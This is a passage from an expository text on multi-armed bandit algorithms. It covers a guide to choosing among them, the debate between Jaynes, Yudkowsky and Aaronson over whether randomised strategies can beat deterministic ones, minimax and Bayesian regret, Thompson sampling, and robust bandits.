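where Z makes them add up to one. The least likely arms get no plays at all until their pᵢ recovers. For the drawn arm, the player divides the loss by qᵢ + 2η√pᵢ, which works like the constant in Exp3-IX but with a different value for each arm. The learning rate is 1/√(K + the player's own total loss so far), so the player keeps learning fast as long as it loses little.

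With these changes, the regret is at most a constant times √(K(K + the player's expected total loss)). That total loss is L\* plus the regret, so the regret R again appears on both sides:

R ≤ c√(K(K + L\* + R)).

Solving for R gives a bound of order √(KL\*) + K, but the constants in the proof are large. With those constants, the bound is about 2,500 when L\* = 1,000. In the running case, it is lower than Tsallis-INF's bound of 4,001 only if L\* is below about 4,650, which is a loss of less than 5% per round.

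### Choosing an algorithm

| What the player knows about the rewards | Reasonable choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws with fixed means, and nothing interferes | Thompson sampling | Lowest regret in the simulations with fixed means |
| Probably stochastic, but with possible interference or shared drift | Tsallis-INF with less noisy estimates | Order ln T if the gaps hold, √(KT) if they do not |
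| The best arm rarely has a loss | Zhang's algorithm | Regret scales with L\* |
| One run matters and an opponent may react | Exp3-IX | Guarantee for a single run |
| The best arm changes during the game | Exp3.S or a pool of strategies | The other bounds compare only with a fixed arm |
| Each reward depends on the last few choices | Exp3 in blocks | Limits policy regret |
| Switching arms is expensive | A version of Tsallis-INF that charges for switches | Limits regret with the cost of switching included |

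The version in the last row comes from *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* by Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi. If each switch costs λ, its regret against an oblivious adversary is of order (λK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √(KT).

A player who cannot place the problem in any row should probably start with Tsallis-INF. In the simulations it adds little regret when the rewards are stochastic, and its regret bound in the running case is 4,001 whatever the rewards. UCB's regret can reach 90,000 if the rewards are not stochastic. A player who needs a guarantee for a single run, however, has to accept slower learning on easy rewards, because Auer and Chiang showed that no algorithm can combine that guarantee with a stochastic regret of order ln T.

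## Whether a deterministic plan could do as well

Every guarantee against arbitrary rewards so far relies on a random draw, which some people find suspicious. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, a prominent advocate of Bayesian probability, held that for any randomised method there is a nonrandomised one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". On this view, a player who chooses at random could do better by thinking longer and working out a deterministic plan.

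### The case against the coin

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended Jaynes's principle against an algorithm that seems to refute it. Weighted majority, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced, combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm predicts the answer with the greater total weight behind it and, once the right answer is known, halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

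If the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so the total weight falls to three quarters or less. After M mistakes it is at most n(3/4)^M. An expert with m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Solving for M gives

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

A randomised version predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". Its chance of a mistake then equals the share of the weight that is wrong, and a similar proof limits its expected number of mistakes to

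1.39m + 2 ln n.

If the best of ten experts makes 20,000 mistakes in 100,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 48,200 and 27,700.

Yudkowsky found this odd. If 70% of the cards in a deck are blue, someone who always guesses blue is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses blue at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. The randomised algorithm guesses like the second person. The randomness can't help by exploring either, because the algorithm learns the right answer whatever it predicts, so the randomised and deterministic versions get the same data and have the same weights in every round.

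Yudkowsky argues that the two bounds assume different adversaries. To make the deterministic version do as badly as possible, an adversary must know each prediction in advance. The proof for the randomised version lets the adversary know everything except the coin tosses. If a recorded string of random bits drove the predictions and the adversary had a copy, the predictions would be as random as before, but the better bound would no longer hold. He concludes that the randomised version does not predict any better, and that its advantage comes entirely from assuming the adversary can't see the coin tosses.

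This led him to predict that on ordinary problems, where no adversary can predict the algorithm's choices, the unrandomised version should do better, provided some experts are right more than half the time. Whether he is right depends on F, the share of the weight on the wrong side in each round. The randomised version errs with probability F, and the unrandomised one errs only if F is above one half. If F is 0.2 in 95% of the rounds and 0.6 in the rest, the randomised version makes about 22,000 mistakes in 100,000 rounds and the unrandomised one makes 5,000. A commenter who simulated both versions with independent experts also found that the randomised one did worse on average.

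Yudkowsky added that a smaller upper bound need not mean fewer mistakes, since the larger bound may be loose. Here, though, the worst cases do differ. If one expert always says yes and the other always says no, an adversary who can predict the deterministic version can make it wrong in all 100,000 rounds, while the better expert is wrong in at most 50,000. On the same sequence, the randomised version makes at most about 69,300 mistakes on average.

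### The convexity argument

The general case against randomising takes one line. A randomised player, as in the proof of the lower bound, amounts to a mixture of deterministic plans, each of which says what to play after every possible record of past rewards. Suppose the reward tables come from a known distribution q. Write μ(d) for the probability of plan d and G_d for its total reward. The mixture earns an average of

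Σ_d μ(d) E_q[G_d],

and an average cannot exceed all of the numbers that go into it. At least one of the plans therefore does as well as the mixture or better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued the other side in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, accepts this, as does every other serious participant in the dispute.

The argument also covers opponents who react to earlier choices, as long as their way of reacting doesn't depend on the player's plan. It fails if the rule that sets the rewards depends on the plan itself. This happens when an adversary reads the player's program, but it can also happen without an adversary. Suppose two senders run the same deterministic program, and their packets get through only if they pick different routes. They start with the same records, so they pick the same route in every round and no packets arrive. If each independently picks one of ten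 routes at random, they collide in one round out of ten on average.

### When feedback depends on the choice

Weighted majority gets the same feedback whatever it predicts, while a bandit algorithm's feedback depends on the arm it chooses. The convexity argument still holds for bandits, because each deterministic plan already includes its own experiments and its responses to them. UCB, for example, explores without any randomness. The argument about the copied coin also holds, since an adversary who sees Exp3's draws can force the same regret of 90,000 on it as on any deterministic rule.

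With bandit feedback, a player can no longer remove the randomness and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Weighted majority computes the same weights whether or not the player chooses at random, but without the random draw Exp3 would have no importance-weighted estimates for the arms it leaves out. A deterministic player has to assume something about how an arm's rewards in the rounds when it is tested relate to its rewards in other rounds.

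A fixed testing schedule can fail by coincidence. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives 0 in every tenth round and 1 otherwise. A player who tests B in exactly those tenth rounds sees only zeros, plays A the rest of the time and ends with a regret of 45,000 over 100,000 rounds. This could happen if B were a server and a backup job happened to run on it whenever the player tested it. A player who tested B in the same number of randomly chosen rounds would soon find that its average reward is about 0.9. With full information, the player would see B's reward in every round, so the schedule would not matter.

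In a later discussion, Yudkowsky objected to any analysis that treats a bit differently depending on whether it is "random" or "deterministic". Once a program has generated a 0 or a 1, he argued, the effect is the same wherever the bit came from. (He made exceptions for intelligent adversaries and for experiments that might accidentally line up with somebody else's.)

Exp3 does not fit this view, since it divides each observed reward by the probability of having drawn the arm. A Bayesian player would ignore that probability because it carries no information about the rewards. Such a player would instead infer the unseen rewards from the observed ones, using a prior distribution over possible reward tables. Exp3's division, called importance weighting, needs no prior, but it does require the arm to be drawn at random.

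Yudkowsky's prediction about ordinary problems also has less support in bandits. In the previous section's simulations with fixed means, two randomised algorithms, Thompson sampling and Tsallis-INF, did better than UCB, the standard deterministic rule. By the convexity argument, some other deterministic plan would have done at least as well as either of them on those rewards.

### Aaronson's and Steinhardt's replies

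Aaronson answered with a puzzle. A string of 100,000 bits contains 25,000 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the solver must say which half. A solver who looks at random positions finds a one after four looks on average, whatever the string. For any deterministic order, there is some string for which the solver must look 25,001 times.

A critic replied that this compares an average with a worst case, since a deterministic solver who alternates between the halves also needs only a few looks on average. But that average is over strings, so it depends on who supplies them, while the random solver's average is over its own coin tosses and holds for every string.

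Aaronson explained that computer scientists study the worst case because they do not presume to know the distribution of inputs, not because they think the world is hostile. If a method works on every input, he asked, "Who needs the risk?" Yudkowsky replied that real inputs have structure, and that once you know their probability distribution, you should work relative to it. Aaronson called this an enormous "once", since people writing a program usually have only a vague idea of what a typical input will be. He also pointed out that poor pseudorandom generators have caused strange errors in simulations with no adversary.

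In *The Power of Noise*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2014) sided with Aaronson. He argued that randomising can be worthwhile even when the opponent is not superintelligent. Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a somewhat better player can stop losing, on average, by choosing at random.

Steinhardt's second argument comes from software design. Engineers build programs from reusable parts, and they can use a part in any program if it works for every input. If a part works only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, any program that uses it has to ensure that they do, and so does any program that uses that program. Nobody can check this condition from a single input. By this standard Exp3 is a good part, because the same code and bound apply to packets and advertisements, provided the rewards stay in range and the draws stay hidden.

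He also considered cases where nobody has a usable model. Researchers who want to know whether a job training programme raises earnings assign people to it at random because they cannot list everything else that affects earnings. A careful model of those influences would let them assign people deterministically, but the purpose of the experiment is often to produce that kind of knowledge. Commenters pointed out that researchers can deliberately balance the groups on the factors they know about, which helps when samples are small. Random assignment is still useful for the factors they don't know about.

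### Worst-case regret and the worst prior

In a game with one round and two arms, suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A deterministic player who picks arm 1 has a regret of 1 if arm 2 is the good one. A player who tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 1/2 whichever arm is good, and no player can guarantee less.

Suppose the player believes that each arm is equally likely to be the good one. Every plan, random or not, then has an average regret of 1/2. This average over a prior is called *Bayesian regret*. Under any other prior, the player could pick the likelier arm and have an average regret below 1/2, so the equal prior is the least favourable. The best worst-case regret therefore equals the best Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior.

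The same equality holds for bandits of any length:

min over players, max over tables, of expected regret
= max over priors, min over players, of Bayesian regret.

The first line is at least as large as the second because a player's worst case is never better than an average over cases. If rewards are 0 or 1, there are finitely many plans and tables, so the bandit problem is a finite zero-sum game in which the player picks a plan and the adversary picks a table. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives the reverse inequality, so the two lines are equal. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) uses the theorem this way for rewards whose distributions change over time.

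Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, applied the equality to a problem with infinitely many arms, the points between 0 and 1, where each round's loss is a convex function of the point chosen. Their priors cover whole sequences of losses, so the rounds can depend on one another in any way. They proved that regret of order √T ln T is possible but did not find an algorithm that achieves it. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, noted that the 2015 proof leaves some measure-theoretic details open, though they expected others could fill them in. They proved their own version assuming only that the number of arms is finite.

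The convexity argument applies to every prior, so some deterministic plan is optimal under the least favourable one. In the one-round game, "always play arm 1" is such a plan, but it has a regret of 1 when arm 2 is good. In the running example, an optimal deterministic plan has a Bayesian regret of at most about 1,070, as shown below, but a regret of at least 90,000 on some table. Bayesian regret averages over a huge number of tables, so one very bad table may hardly affect it. For instance, if the prior consists of fair coin tosses, each table of a million entries has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000).

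The best randomised player mixes plans that are all optimal under the least favourable prior. In the one-round game, the plans are to choose arm 1 or to choose arm 2, each with probability 1/2. Someone who believed the prior would consider these plans equally good and see no reason to randomise between them, so randomising matters only if the prior is wrong.

### Thompson sampling

To use the equality, a researcher needs a player whose Bayesian regret is small for every prior, and the usual choice is Thompson sampling. In its general form, the player updates the prior after each observation and draws each arm with the current probability that it will be the best arm over the whole game.

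The proof shows that Thompson sampling can only have high regret in rounds where it learns a lot. In a given round, let αᵢ be the probability that arm i is the best, which is also the probability of drawing it. Let mᵢ be the expected loss of arm i given the past, and mᵢⱼ its expected loss given also that arm j is the best. The expected regret of the round is

Σᵢ αᵢ(mᵢ − mᵢᵢ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this is at most

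K Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ(mᵢ − mᵢⱼ)².

The double sum is large if the loss that the player is about to see depends strongly on which arm is best. Pinsker's inequality limits it to half the information, measured by relative entropy, that the round provides about the best arm. There are only K candidates for the best arm, so the player can gain at most ln K of information about it over the whole game. The squares of the round-by-round regrets therefore add up to at most (K ln K)/2 on average, and over T rounds

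Bayesian regret ≤ √(KT ln K / 2).

Russo and Van Roy found this argument for rewards that are independent from round to round, and Bubeck and colleagues showed that it works for any prior over sequences. In the running case the bound is about 1,073. By the minimax equality, it also applies to the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee, which therefore lies between 240 and 1,073 in that case. Lattimore and Szepesvári replaced the entropy with the square-root function used in Tsallis-INF and obtained √(2KT). This bound has no logarithm, but it is larger than the earlier one when there are fewer than 55 arms. For the ten arms of the running case, it is about 1,414.

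These results show only that a player with such a guarantee exists. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes that a method with small Bayesian regret for every prior is not an algorithm for the adversarial problem, because it must be given the prior. For ordinary bandits, Zimmert and Lattimore closed this gap by connecting the Bayesian analysis to the analysis of follow-the-regularised-leader. That connection led to the algorithm described earlier, with a leading term of √(2KT).

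If Thompson sampling's prior is correct, some deterministic plan would do at least as well, so the algorithm does not need its randomness for protection. But finding that plan can mean choosing an arm for every possible record of rewards, and even with rewards of 0 or 1, there are about 2^100,000 such records by the end of the running example. Drawing from the current beliefs is far easier and loses little. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) proves that if the arms are drawn independently from known priors, Thompson sampling plays a suboptimal arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy, and no smaller factor is possible in general.

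However, the thinking Jaynes recommends is sometimes essential. In some games with other kinds of feedback, the only way to identify the best arm is to play one that is certainly not the best. Thompson sampling never plays that arm, so its regret can grow in proportion to T, while a player who plans ahead would play it early.

The prior over the arms' means need not be accurate if the rewards are independent draws with fixed means. A common version for rewards of 0 or 1 counts each arm's successes and failures and starts by treating every mean as equally likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives its regret as at most of order √(KT ln T) for any true means, which is about 3,400 in the running case, ignoring constants. The assumption that the means stay fixed matters more, as the earlier simulations with drifting means showed.

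Thompson sampling can handle arbitrary rewards if its prior describes the adversary's future moves instead of fixed means. *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) studies a player who sees every arm's reward after each round and treats all future rewards as independent random noise. In each round the player simulates the rest of the game, adds the simulated rewards to the real totals so far, and plays the arm with the highest sum. The player's regret is the amount expected if the prior were right plus an excess caused by the prior being wrong. With a suitable noise distribution, both parts are at most of order √(T ln K) against any adversary.

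Under this prior, all arms have the same expected reward in every future round, so all plans have the same expected regret. A player who believed the prior could just as well play arm 1 throughout. The random simulation doesn't change the regret this player expects, but it limits the excess when the real rewards are nothing like noise.

### How far to trust the prior

Both sides accept the mathematics, so they disagree about how much a player should rely on a prior. In the running case, suppose a deterministic plan has a regret of 1,200 when its prior is right, like UCB on the ten coins in the previous section, and 90,000 on its worst table. Tsallis-INF has an expected regret of at most 4,001 on any table, so it is the better choice on average if the chance of meeting the worst table is above about 3%.

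A Bayesian player can include this 3% in the prior. The convexity argument then applies again, so some deterministic plan is at least as good as Tsallis-INF under the enlarged prior. But that plan also has a table on which its regret is at least 90,000, and the player has to trust that the enlarged prior gives that table the right probability. Adding more possibilities to the prior never eliminates such tables, though it may make them too unlikely to matter.

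Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued that worst cases are fairly likely even without an enemy. A short program's worst input has a short description ("the worst input for this program"), and the world produces simple patterns more often than arbitrary ones. For example, the simplest form of the sorting method quicksort is slowest on lists that are already in order, which are common. UCB's worst table is also a simple repeating pattern. Yudkowsky answered that an environment too regular for a player to treat as random probably has enough structure to be worth exploiting. He presented this as a theoretical expectation, not an observation.

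The evidence supports him when the player knows what the structure is. A sender who knows that one route is better by day and another by night should use that knowledge. But this is not an argument against randomising, because a randomised player can use it too. Exp4, for example, can run with eleven strategies, ten that always recommend one arm and one that follows the Bayesian's plan. Its expected total is then at most about 4,060 below that of the best of the eleven. (The plan has to make its recommendations from the data that Exp4 collects, which may be less useful than what it would have collected itself.)

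In some situations a correct prior may be impossible in principle. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns well against every member of the class may not belong to the class. If it does not, and one player uses it, the other player's prior has ruled out the opponent it actually faces. More generally, a learner cannot have a complete model of an environment that contains other agents as complex as itself.

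### Robust bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) takes a middle course, in which the player trusts a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. With a single prior, some deterministic choice is always among the best, but with a set of priors a random choice can be strictly better. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the player wins $100 for naming the colour of the next ball drawn. The player is sure only that the chance of red is between 40% and 60%. A bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, but if the player chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin, the bet is worth $50 whatever the urn contains.

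In a robust bandit, originally called an imprecise bandit, each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions. The player knows several hypotheses about which set belongs to which arm, but not which one is true. In each round, an adversary sees which arm the player chose and picks any distribution from that arm's set. The player tries to match the best average reward that someone who knew the sets could guarantee.

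Suppose one route delivers at least 60% of its packets on average and another at least 50%, and nothing else about them is certain. For 100,000 packets, the benchmark is 60,000 delivered. If the second route delivers everything, a player who stays on the first and delivers 60,000 has no regret against this benchmark, but an ordinary regret of 40,000. The weaker benchmark makes it possible to handle problems that are otherwise too hard.

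Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady total number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. Stochastic bandit methods do not apply because they require a fixed distribution, which the trips do not follow. The usual adversarial methods do not help either, because there are infinitely many possible settings and a small change in the lights may cause a sudden change in traffic. Kosoy's algorithm still has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

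The adversary in this model chooses after seeing the arm, so drawing the arm at random hides nothing from it. To benefit from the coin toss in the urn example, a player has to treat "toss a coin" as a separate arm. For the same reason, a learner can do well in this model without drawing arms at random.

Kosoy's earlier result had no guarantee on computing time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a class they call linear robust bandits. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls of any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that limit the average outcome of each arm. Ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case, and their lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

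The algorithm gives each arm a score, which is the lowest value over all outcomes of

reward + λ × (how unlike past observations the outcome would be).

A bad outcome thus lowers an arm's score only if it resembles something the player has already seen. The player picks the arm with the highest score and keeps playing it until its average outcome is surprising enough, then updates the record of past observations and recomputes the scores. Only about ln T updates can occur, because each one rules out a substantial part of what could still surprise the player. Ignoring constants, each update adds about λ to the regret and each round adds about 1/λ, so λ = √T gives the stated bound. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order T^(2/3), and the language model GPT 6 Astra improved it to √T.

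Small changes to the model make the problem much harder. It becomes NP-hard if the outcomes lie in a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations that define the hypotheses are slightly more complicated. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP. In these cases even a player who knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best arm.

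Exp3 already solves the problem when the number of arms is finite, so none of this machinery is necessary. The arm with the best guarantee earns at least that much on average, whatever distributions the adversary picks, so the regret against the robust benchmark never exceeds the ordinary pseudo-regret. In the running case, the loss version of Exp3 keeps this regret below 2,146 without needing any of the sets as input.
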